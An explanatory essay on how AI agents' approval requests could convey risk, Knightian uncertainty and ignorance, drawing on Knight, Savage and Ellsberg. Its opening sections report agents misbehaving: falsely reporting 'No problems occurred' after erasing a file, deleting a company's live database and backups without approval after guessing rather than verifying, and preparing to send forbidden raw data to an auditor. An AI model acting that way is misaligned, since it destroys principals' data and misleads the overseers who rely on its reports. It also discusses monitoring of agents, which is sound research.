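# Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance in what AI agents disclose before acting

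## What a person needs to know before approving an AI agent's action

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, operates other programs to carry out a task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine such a model with ordinary non-AI components to call external tools, such as a file editor, a web browser, an email account or a database. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can approve or refuse its actions. Before some actions, the agent stops and sends the principal an approval request, a message that describes the proposed action and asks for permission to take it.

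*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor act. The principal types in a task. The model responds with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. A separate program, the harness, reads the call and runs the tool on the principal's machine, with the principal's access rights. The harness feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next call, and the cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the task ends. When the harness requests approval, it holds the call before running it, shows the principal some description of it and waits for a yes or a no.

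How often agents ask the user to decide depends on the product. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four did so at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission policy. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, did not let the researchers set a permission policy for that browser.

### Why the principal depends on the agent's account

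Suppose an AI agent working on a company's computer systems asks a manager for approval to move the customer database to a new server. The manager can read the request, and perhaps the exact command, but can't learn from either how often such moves fail, which other systems read from the old server, or how long a repair would take. The manager could find out, but delegated the job to avoid having to do that. The decision therefore depends largely on disclosure, meaning what the agent tells the manager about the action's possible consequences and the limits of its own knowledge.

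Many approval requests contain almost no disclosure. As Zhong and colleagues point out, the prompts in coding agents show commands but not their effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. Under a stricter standard in teaching slides from UT Austin, approval must bind "the exact effect whose consequences the operator evaluated". The slides' sample request, to publish a make-up quiz, lists the student, the opening and closing times, a digital fingerprint of the questions and the conditions that must hold beforehand. These details specify the action precisely, but the standard depends on somebody having evaluated the consequences, which is the hard part when the action is a database move.

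The principal also can't assume that the agent's account is right. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account of what had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People file public reports when things go badly, so we can infer little about ordinary use from these percentages.

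The forecast matters less when the user can undo the action. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their own commands undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. But some effects can't be undone, such as a leaked password. Among the harms with a known outcome in the 290 reports, 40% were beyond recovery. For such actions, the principal has to decide based on what the agent discloses beforehand.

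Principals may approve requests without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, as the company concedes, so the figure alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one prompt containing a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a stake in the results, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with the automated check.

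The same users, however, reject 39% of Claude's plans. People may push back more readily when a message describes what will happen than when it shows a line of code, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Moving a live customer database is such a change. Automated checks seem likely to leave principals with fewer but more consequential requests to review.

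### Probability, expected value and calibration

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that expresses how likely an event is. It may be based on a count. If 3 of the last 100 parcels from a shop arrived late, the next one has roughly a 3% chance of arriving late, provided that nothing important has changed. It may also express only someone's degree of confidence. People have long disagreed about whether to treat that kind of probability the same way as one based on a count, and much of the theory of approval depends on the answer.

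The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent asks to buy a non-refundable train ticket for $200 when a fully refundable one costs $260. The non-refundable ticket costs $200 whether or not the trip happens. If there is a 10% chance that the trip is cancelled, the refundable ticket costs $260 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, which averages $234, so the non-refundable ticket is the better buy. If the chance is 30%, the refundable ticket averages $182 and is the better buy. A principal who sees the two prices without the probability of cancellation cannot tell which ticket is the better buy.

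Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an agent puts the chance of harm at 5% for many requests, it is well calibrated at that level when harm follows in about 5% of them. If harm follows in 20%, its estimates are far too low. A single request can't show whether an agent is well calibrated, because a harm with a stated chance of 5% should sometimes occur. Calibration alone is also not enough for a principal. If one request in twenty leads to harm overall, an agent that states 5% for every request is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its estimates to tell a dangerous action from a safe one.

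### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

The agent that wants to move the customer database may stand in any of three relations to what could go wrong.

Under risk, the agent can list the possible outcomes, and the evidence supports a definite probability for each. For example, the hosting company has logged thousands of similar moves, and the log shows what share failed.

Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the agent can list the possible outcomes, but the evidence does not support a single probability for each. For example, the move might clash with an old billing system written only for this company, and nobody can say precisely how likely that is.

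Under ignorance, some possible outcomes are missing from the list: the move has an effect that nobody has thought of. (A concrete example would spoil the case, since an effect that someone can name is already on the list.)

Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, draw the same distinctions for financial crises, separating known events with known or estimable likelihoods, known events with unknown probabilities, and events that nobody conceived to be possible before they occurred. They count the third kind as Knightian uncertainty too, while observing that Knight never stated whether people facing uncertainty know the set of possible events, though he implied that they do. The narrower use of the term, which covers only known events, is more practical for approval requests. An agent that doesn't know the odds of a billing clash can still name the clash, and the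 manager can telephone the billing department. An agent in ignorance can report at most that its list of possible events is probably incomplete.

Barth and Schreft also distinguish rare events from unknown ones. Someone who calls a storm a once-in-a-century event is claiming to understand well how often such storms come. By the same reasoning, a database failure that happens in one move out of ten thousand is a risk, and a small one, as long as the count behind that figure is sound. The billing clash is different because nobody knows how likely it is, and it may be quite likely.

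Risk, uncertainty and ignorance describe particular consequences of an action, and one request will usually involve several of them. The database move has a recorded failure rate, a possible clash with the billing system that has no recorded rate, and perhaps consequences nobody has foreseen. If the agent sums this up as "95% safe", the manager cannot tell whether the figure comes from the log of past moves, includes a guess about the billing system, or allows for consequences nobody listed.

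### Facts the agent has not checked

An unchecked fact is one that the agent could establish with reasonable effort before acting. For example, one command would show whether a new server has enough disk space, so an agent that calls this "unclear" is closer to admitting that it hasn't looked than to reporting uncertainty.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported founder Jeremy Crane's account of what happened. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix it, the agent deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the latest backups, which were on the same volume. The newest copy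 PocketOS could then recover was three months old, though Railway later restored the more recent data.

The agent sent no approval request, but the usual prompt might not have helped much anyway. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab shows the command, a short instruction that names a deletion operation and identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits. Nothing in it indicates live customer data or backups.

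Railway's documentation stated where the backups were, and anyone who looked could have found this out before the deletion, so this was not a case of ignorance, even though nobody seems to have considered that the backups could be lost. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had not read the documentation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* rightly warns against treating such text as a confession, since a model generates it from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. But the information was available whether or not the agent's account is accurate.

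How much an agent can find out before acting depends partly on how much work it does. Rehearsing a change on a copy of the database might show whether it breaks the billing system, but would take a day. If the agent says "the chance of a clash is unknown", it can mean that it tried the rehearsal and learned little, decided the rehearsal wasn't worth the effort, or never thought of it. The person approving the action would want to know which, because if the agent never thought of a rehearsal, the sensible reply is to ask it to investigate further.

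### Facts the agent knows and the principal does not

Ignorance always belongs to somebody. Barth and Schreft cite an example from the writer Nassim Taleb: the attacks of September 11, 2001 were unimaginable to many people, but not to those who planned them. Barth and Schreft want a definition of the unforeseeable that does not vary with the observer, which makes sense for people who design rules for a whole financial system. An approval request has two parties, and what one of them has never considered may be plain to the other. (An agent "knows" a fact, in the sense that matters here, when the fact is available to the model as it writes the request.)

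*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Midway, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user sees nothing wrong, because the recipient is correct and the file name doesn't suggest that the file contains raw data. The agent's own record of its work shows that it does, which makes sending the file forbidden.

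Their experiment measured how much passing on such facts helps. Eighty volunteers, twenty for each of four versions of the approval request, judged twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional short description, people approved 55.0% of the violating requests. Adding the exact inputs to the tool reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The last version contained the same facts as the log but joined them into a statement of what the action would bring about, and the rate was 24.2%. That last difference may be noise, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 more. The larger drop came from supplying the facts. People also took longer to decide with the fullest version (a median of 33.2 seconds, against 16.3 with the short one)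 and approved fewer of the harmless requests (85.8%, against 91.7%). The groups were small, and few people at work see violations in half the requests they review.

Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor instead of relying on the agent to disclose this information. The monitor recorded the agent's actions, traced where each file came from, and returned a verdict of "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returned "unknown" when its record of the file's history was incomplete. Better record-keeping would close this gap in the evidence about the past, which makes it different from Knightian uncertainty about how a billing system will behave tomorrow.

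The manager may also know something that is missing from the agent's information, such as that the accounts department closes its books tonight. The agent cannot disclose a fact it lacks, but if it lists what it has considered instead of only asking "Approve?", the manager has a chance to notice what is missing.

An agent can resolve many unknowns by looking things up and telling the person what it finds, but it cannot find a failure rate where no record exists or list an effect no one has thought of. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open the separate question of when an agent should interrupt a person at all. The question here is what the agent must say, once it does ask, under risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance for the person's approval to mean something. The answer is best traced from 1921, when Knight distinguished the chances people can measure from those they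 cannot.

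## Knight and Savage on which chances can be measured, 1921 to 1954

In the standard theory of perfect competition, the price of a product falls to the cost of making it. If bakeries earn more than that, other people open bakeries until the surplus is gone. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight set out to explain why some firms still go on making profits and others losses.

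In Knight's account, a manufacturer hires workers at a fixed wage today and sells the product months later, at a price nobody knows yet. If conditions change in between, a gap can open between cost and selling price. But change alone would not produce profit, because people who foresaw it would bid wages up or down until the gap closed. Nor would unforeseen events produce profit if people knew every possible outcome and its probability, because they could budget for the losses. Knight concluded that profit must come from uncertainty that nobody can measure.

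### Dice, fires, champagne and a factory

Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. He called the first "a priori", which is calculated without data. A perfect die has six identical faces, so the chance of a six is one in six, and he thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. He believed such cases almost never occur in business.

A statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can work out from general principles how many buildings in a town will burn down next year, but an insurer can look up how many burned in the past. Those past cases are the reference class, and the figure is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the case at hand. Knight repeated a warning from the statistics textbooks of his time. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States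 because the general population includes infants and old people, not because the Philippines was a healthier place. An agent invites the same mistake if it quotes the failure rate of all database moves when the database in question is far older than most.

An estimate is needed when a chance can be neither calculated nor found by counting past cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to invest heavily in extra capacity. The manufacturer measures what can be measured and then makes a judgment. No formula gives the probability that this judgment is wrong, and there are too few similar expansions to show how often such judgments are wrong.

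Counting matters to Knight because it can turn a loss into an ordinary cost. He took an example from the economist Hans von Mangoldt, in which some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but roughly the same share burst every year. Suppose the share is 5%. A producer with 10,000 bottles expects to lose 500, and will lose between 457 and 543 in about 19 years out of 20. If each bottle costs $10 to make, the producer has to charge about $10.53 for each unbroken bottle to break even, and can treat the burst ones as an expense like labour or glass. Somebody with ten bottles can't plan this way, because they have a 60% chance of losing none and a 9% chance of losing two or more.

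If each of n bottles bursts with probability p, the share lost typically differs from p by about √(p(1−p)/n), so with a hundred times as many bottles, the share varies a tenth as much. This assumes that the bottles burst independently, and the formula would not hold if a heatwave burst them all at once. Fire insurance makes losses more predictable for owners of single buildings, as a large cellar does for a champagne producer.

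The factory expansion happens only once, so a loss can't average out over many similar decisions. Knight admitted that a loose enough idea of similarity will always yield some class of cases, such as all past factory expansions, whose successes someone could count. But he found it hard to imagine anyone basing the decision on such a figure. He also admitted that statistical probabilities and estimates differ only in degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and hardly any decision is entirely without comparison. An adviser who calls a chance unmeasurable is therefore claiming that the available reference classes are too poor to rely on, and it would help to name those classes.

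Knight conceded that when a person faces one case in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to their conduct. Someone who must bet once on a ball from an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black balls, has to treat the two colours as equally likely. But he thought that sensible people rarely treat a case as wholly isolated, except when their whole fortune or their life is at stake. Like the champagne producer, a manager who approves hundreds of small requests a year would find a measured failure rate very useful. But if a single request could ruin the company, there would be no later cases to make up the loss.

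### The estimate and how far to trust it

Knight observed that a businessman forms the best estimate he can and is then likely to estimate the probability that it is correct. His actions depend as much on his confidence in the estimate as on how favourable it is. The economist Irving Fisher had argued that there is only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. Knight insisted that there are two, and an adviser can report both: "I'd put the chance of a clash with the billing system at 20%, but I have never seen a system like this one."

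Knight was less clear about how to combine the two probabilities. He describes a person's felt uncertainty as their product. Suppose an adviser thinks that a project has an 80% chance of success and is 75% sure that the reasoning behind this figure is sound. The product is 60%, but that can't be the chance of success, because the project might succeed even if the reasoning is unsound. If its chance in that case is 40%, its overall chance is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 70%.

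His account of where confidence should come from is more useful. The expansion may be unique, but the manufacturer has made many other predictions, and people can group those. Knight thought an astonishing number of decisions rest on such opinions about how good somebody's judgment is. An adviser's confidence is a worse guide because, as Knight noted, it is largely independent of the judgment's true value. *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2010) connects Knight's remarks on people's belief in their own luck with later psychological research on overconfidence. So when an adviser says "I'm fairly sure", the listener would do better to ask how often the adviser has been right about similar things.

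John Maynard Keynes, whose *A Treatise on Probability* also appeared in 1921, separated a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it. The observed failure rate is 30% whether 3 of 10 past database moves failed or 300 of 1,000, but the larger record carries far more weight. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Weight isn't quite the same as Knight's trust in an estimate, because a thousand moves of the wrong kind of database are a lot of evidence but still a poor basis for a forecast.

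### What Knight meant by uncertainty

Economists have argued about Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty almost since he drew it. *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm* (Langlois and Cosgel, 1993) describes the oldest reading, in which people can assign probabilities to outcomes under risk but not under uncertainty. This reading made the distinction easy to discard. Once economists took probability to be a person's own degree of confidence, they could assign a probability to any outcome, so all uncertainty counted as risk.

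LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, reject that reading. They argue that Knight accepted that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. Markets can collapse because insured people take less care (moral hazard) or because those who most expect a loss buy the most cover (adverse selection). The factory fits this well enough, since an owner insured against failure has less reason to make the expansion succeed. But Knight also wrote that "practical difficulties may prevent insurance even where the risk is determinate" (quoted in *The Geneva Risk and Insurance Review 2010*), which would mean that a chance can be uninsurable and still count as a risk.

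Langlois and Cosgel think the problem arises before anyone assigns a probability, because people facing uncertainty don't know how to classify what might happen. They contrast this with the used-car market, where the seller may know that a car is bad when the buyer doesn't, but both know that good and bad cars exist. On their reading of Knight, people facing uncertainty lack even these shared categories. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, draw a similar conclusion from Knight's published and unpublished writings. They argue that the set of possibilities is unknowable, partly because entrepreneurs change what is possible by doing new things.

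Knight's text gives this last reading less support than its defenders suggest. They rely on his remark that with estimates there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". But Knight usually uses "instances" to mean cases, such as buildings exposed to fire, rather than outcomes. The manufacturer in his example can list the main outcomes of an expansion (it makes money, breaks even or loses money) but has no comparable expansions to count. Knight does mention "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected" that they hardly count as errors of judgment, but he adds them "for completeness", as a separate factor. Most of what he wrote seems to concern people who know roughly what could happen but have no good reference class.

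### Probabilities revealed by bets

Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher writing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, provided the reply to Knight. They thought his requirements for a probability were too strict, and treated a probability as a fact about a person, shown by the bets that person is willing to make. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compares Ramsey's method with how economists infer people's preferences from what they buy.

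*On rereading Savage* (2021) explains the method with two people and a cake. John cuts the cake and Patrick chooses a piece, so John cuts as evenly as he can. The same approach works for a ticket that pays $100 if Donald Trump wins re-election. John names a price, and Patrick decides whether to sell John the ticket at that price or buy it from him. If John thinks the chance is 25%, he should name $25. If he named $40, Patrick could sell him an overpriced ticket, and if he named $10, Patrick could buy an underpriced one. John doesn't need to have a figure in mind beforehand, and the method doesn't require a record of similar elections.

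Bets also show why a person's probabilities should be consistent. Suppose a manager would pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the database move breaks the billing system, and $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the manager both tickets collects $110 and pays out $100 whatever happens. Bookmakers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The manager can avoid it only if the two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

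Binmore points out two gaps in this argument. First, consistency doesn't make a probability accurate. Prices of $1 and $99 also add up to $100, and a gambler who feels lucky at roulette can bet consistently on the wrong odds. Second, the argument assumes that people must always take one side or the other of any bet. Binmore doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by such a rule. A manager who would buy the first ticket only below $20 and sell it only above $60 is not open to a Dutch book on that ticket, but has not revealed one specific probability.

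### Savage's omelet and the sure-thing principle

The American statistician Leonard Savage built the most complete version of the theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) describes a decision in terms of states of the world, acts, and the consequence of each act in each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

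| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

The cook's choice reveals what the cook believes about the egg. Suppose that washing a saucer is as bad as losing a tenth of an egg, and that spoiling the omelet is as bad as losing five. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has an expected loss of five eggs times the chance that the egg is rotten, while using the saucer has a certain loss of a tenth of an egg. The two losses are equal when the chance is 2%. A cook who chooses the saucer over the bowl therefore acts as if the chance were at least 2%, whether or not the cook thought of a number.

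To get from choices like this to a probability for every event, Savage needed rules that any reasonable person would accept. The best known is the sure-thing principle, which says that if a person would prefer one act to another on learning that an event happens, and also on learning that it doesn't, they should prefer it before they know. For example, a businessman thinking of buying a property considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, without working out the odds.

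It follows that people should ignore whatever two acts have in common. If a manager is comparing two plans for moving the database, and both cancel the move if a test fails, the manager only has to ask which plan is better if the test passes. This seems hard to deny, though Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in 1961 in which many careful people violate it. The principle also needs care when an act affects the event. A rehearsal can change whether the move fails, so the manager can't dismiss it as wasted if the move is going to fail and unnecessary if it is going to succeed, even though that argument resembles the businessman's. Pearl's *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016) re-examines the principle using such causal reasoning.

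From seven postulates Savage derived a probability P for each state and a utility U for each consequence, meaning a number for how much the person wants it. The person prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ P(s) U(f(s)) > Σ P(s) U(g(s)),

where each sum runs over all the states s, and f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. Savage meant this mainly as a standard for checking one's own decisions, much as people use logic to check their beliefs. He knew that people often fall short of it.

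### Whether one number is enough

Savage's person has a probability but, unlike Knight's businessman, no separate degree of trust in it. Savage illustrated the difficulty with someone who thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally likely, and also that four or more heads in five tosses is more likely than heads on the first two. The first opinion implies chances of 6/32 and 8/32, which contradicts the second. Most people would give up the second opinion because they feel surer of the first, but Savage had no way to define "surer" and called this a shortcoming of his theory.

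Savage rejected an obvious remedy, attaching probabilities to probabilities, on grounds he credited to Max Woodbury. Someone who gives one figure a 75% chance and another a 25% chance can average the two, as in the project that came out at 70%, and is then back to a single number. Savage also feared an endless series of probabilities of probabilities.

For a single bet, Woodbury's point seems right. It is less convincing when the person can gather evidence before betting, as one of Savage's examples suggests. Someone may give a 50% chance to heads on the first toss of a penny while being convinced that it is a trick coin that lands always heads or always tails. After one toss, that person is sure how every later toss will land. Someone who believes the coin is fair also starts at 50%, but stays there after the first toss. Savage's theory does capture the difference, because the first person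 gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/4. De Finetti had proved more generally that anyone who thinks the order of heads and tails doesn't matter, however long the series, can be treated as having probabilities over an unknown bias in the coin. An "unknown chance" therefore needs no new kind of probability.

But an adviser who reports only "50%" leaves this out. If an agent gives a 50% chance that the backups are on the volume it wants to delete, the manager should have it check first. A 50% chance that customers will dislike a redesign, however, may be the best estimate anyone can get. Savage later became slightly less insistent on a single number. In a footnote to the 1972 edition, he called it "tempting" to represent unsure opinions by a set of probabilities.

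### Small worlds

Savage's method requires a list of possible states, such as an egg being good or rotten. If a cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelet, Savage splits each state by the answer to that question, which makes four states instead of two. This works for any doubt the cook can put into words.

Taken to its limit, the method would require a person to list every possible course of their life, in every possible state of the world, and choose one plan now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People have to work with a small world, a simplified problem in which they can list everything relevant in advance. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

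A small world, as Savage defined it, ignores some distinctions between states but doesn't leave any states out. A cook who considers only whether the sixth egg is good or rotten is ignoring the weather, but both of those states include every kind of weather. A database plan whose only states are "the copy succeeds" and "the copy fails" also covers every case, including one in which the copy succeeds and the billing system breaks. But the plan treats every successful copy as a good result, when one that breaks the billing system might be a disaster for the company.

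Savage worked out a subtler problem, in which people satisfy all his postulates but their bets still imply the wrong probability. Suppose a sunny summer has a 50% chance, and a convertible is worth three times as much to its owner in a sunny summer as in a wet one. Someone who can win the car by betting on the right weather will value the bet on sun three times as highly as the bet on rain. An observer who assumes the car's value is fixed will infer a 75% chance of sun. Bets are a reliable measure of beliefs only when the prize's value doesn't depend on the event.

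Binmore argues that later economists forgot that Savage had restricted his theory to small worlds, and applied it everywhere. In a small world, people can consider in advance how they would respond to anything they might learn, and correct their opinions until those opinions are consistent. In a large world they will meet events whose implications they never examined, and it can then be reasonable to rethink everything instead of adjusting the old probabilities by formula. Savage was a little less restrictive than Binmore suggests, since he thought that people tackle practically all their decisions by defining small worlds, but he offered no test for whether someone had defined one well.

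### What each would have an adviser report

Suppose Knight and Savage were each advising the company on its database move. Knight would give a probability for a failed copy, based on the log of similar moves, and would ask how closely those moves resembled this one. For the clash with the billing system, he would give an estimate, label it as one, and say how far he trusted it and how his past estimates had turned out. He would object to a summary that merged the two into one percentage.

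Savage would also put a number on the chance of a clash, with good reason. If the move saves $5,000 and a clash would cost $50,000, a manager who cares only about expected cost and approves the move is acting as if that chance were below 10%, even if nobody states a probability. The manager may as well see the figure, check it against other opinions and dispute it. Forecasting tournaments later tested whether such figures for one-off events deserve any trust.

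Knight could accept the figure and still want to know its basis. If the manager must decide at once, a 9% chance favours approval whether it comes from hundreds of similar systems or from a hunch, as he conceded. If the manager can wait a day for a rehearsal, there is much more reason to wait when the figure comes from a hunch.

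## Ellsberg's urns and the theory of ambiguity, 1961 to 2005

Knight had conceded that a person betting once on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls must treat the colours alike. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, reported that most people do, but still prefer to bet on an urn they know is half red and half black. His two coloured-ball problems make it difficult to infer a person's probabilities from their choices, as Savage wanted to do.

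### Two urns, and one urn with three colours

The first problem has two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A player who draws the colour they bet on wins $100. With either urn, most people don't mind which colour they bet on. But most would rather draw from Urn II if they have to bet on red, and also if they have to bet on black. On Savage's reading, the first choice shows that they give red in Urn I a chance below 50%, and the second shows the same for black, but the two chances should add up to 100%.

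The second problem uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red ball (30 in the urn) | Black ball (0 to 60) | Yellow ball (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
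| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. Write r, b and y for the probabilities of the three colours. Then:

Preferring a bet on red to a bet on black implies that r > b. Preferring a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow implies that b + y > r + y, so b > r.

No numbers satisfy both lines. Risk aversion can't explain the choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing and only the chance of winning differs. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the size of that payment shouldn't affect which bet is better.

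The player in this problem knows that the chance of red is one in three, that the chance of black or yellow is two in three, and that no other colour can turn up, but doesn't know the chance of black alone or yellow alone. Ellsberg called this ambiguity, and it is what people usually mean by Knightian uncertainty. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information, so somebody with plenty of information can still face a lot of ambiguity if the sources contradict each other. His examples from outside the urn were the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

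### How many people choose this way

Ellsberg said he gathered his evidence under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Zappia (2015) explains in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* that he ran no experimental sessions and mostly put the problems to academics in seminars at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern, Yale and RAND. He reported no counts of their answers, so we can't infer from his evidence how common the pattern is.

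Savage meant his axioms as a standard, so Ellsberg wanted to know whether people who understood them would change their answers once they saw that those answers conflicted with the axioms. Some theorists, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms from the start. The statistician Howard Raiffa felt drawn to the choices the axioms forbid, felt guilty about it and went back to analysing the problem. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, kept their choices after thinking them over. For this purpose, a few experts are better evidence than many students, who might have misunderstood the question.

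*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews the controlled experiments that followed. Most found ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones, among business owners, actuaries and executives as well as students. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) varied the number of red balls in an urn of 100 from 20 to 50. Everyone should bet against red when there are very few red balls and on red when there are very many. Violations of the sure-thing principle were most common when 33 balls were red, where it is hardest to judge whether red or one of the other colours is more likely.

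In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) showed 142 people at a Canadian university four urns of ten balls each. They bet on a colour of their choice in each urn, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The prize was $2 for 104 of them and $20 for the other 38. Only 28 people (20%) asked the same price for the urn with five balls of each colour and the urn with an unknown mix. The other 80% includes people who preferred the unknown urn and anyone whose two prices differed slightly.

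On the other hand, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, found that a large majority of their subjects were neutral towards ambiguity and few were averse to it. Their subjects chose which events to bet on, so they had no reason to suspect that the experimenter had rigged the urn against them. That can't by itself explain the difference from Halevy's results, since his subjects chose their colours too. The way the question is asked clearly matters, because in several of the experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi review, aversion shrank when people priced the bets separately instead of comparing them side by side. It seems safe to say that many people dislike ambiguity and many don't, but the results seem to vary too much to give a reliable percentage.

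People's attitude to ambiguity also depends on how likely the outcome is. Suppose one urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours and another holds the same colours in an unknown mix. Ellsberg guessed that many people who bet on a single colour would choose the unknown urn, because a 10% chance is poor and the unknown one may be better. Later experiments supported his guess and found the reverse for losses, where people tend to dislike ambiguity about a small chance of losing something and mind it less as the loss becomes more likely. Most approval requests concern a small chance of harm, which is where we should expect principals to care most about ambiguity.

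### Whether it is a mistake

Halevy's other two urns tested whether people could combine chances correctly. In one, a ticket drawn from a bag set the number of red balls, from 0 to 10. In the other, a draw decided whether the balls were all red or all black. Both gave a 50% chance of winning, in two steps instead of one. Only 23 people priced these two urns the same as the plain half-and-half urn, and 22 of them were also neutral towards the unknown urn. This seems to count against ambiguity aversion, because it suggests that people who can combine chances correctly don't have it.

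A later experiment with students and policy makers, *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), makes that conclusion less secure. Most subjects combined known chances correctly when the sums were simple enough. Their attitude to ambiguity was much more closely tied to how they handled a second layer of subjective uncertainty, which had no stated chances to combine. Some aversion is probably still a mistake. Jabarian (2022) describes an experiment in which people may avoid ambiguity even though the risky alternative is "objectively" worse for them, which is hard to defend.

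### Ellsberg's rule

Ellsberg also proposed a rule that would produce the common choices. The person forms a best estimate of the probabilities but keeps in mind a set of other estimates that the evidence doesn't exclude. They work out the expected payoff of each act on the best estimate, and then on whichever estimate in the set is worst for that act. The value of the act is

ρ × (best-estimate payoff) + (1 − ρ) × (worst payoff),

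where ρ, a number from 0 to 1, is the person's confidence in the best estimate. For the three-colour urn, suppose that the best estimate is one third for each colour, that the evidence allows any mix of black and yellow, and that ρ is one half.

| Bet | Best-estimate payoff | Worst payoff the evidence allows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.3 | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| Black | $33.3 | $0 | $16.7 |
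| Red or yellow | $66.7 | $33.3 | $50 |
| Black or yellow | $66.7 | $66.7 | $66.7 |

Ranking the bets by their worst payoff puts red above black, and black or yellow above red or yellow, which matches what most people say they prefer. "Worst payoff" here means the lowest expected payoff that the evidence allows. If the person looked only at the worst single result, all four bets would be equal, because any of them can pay nothing.

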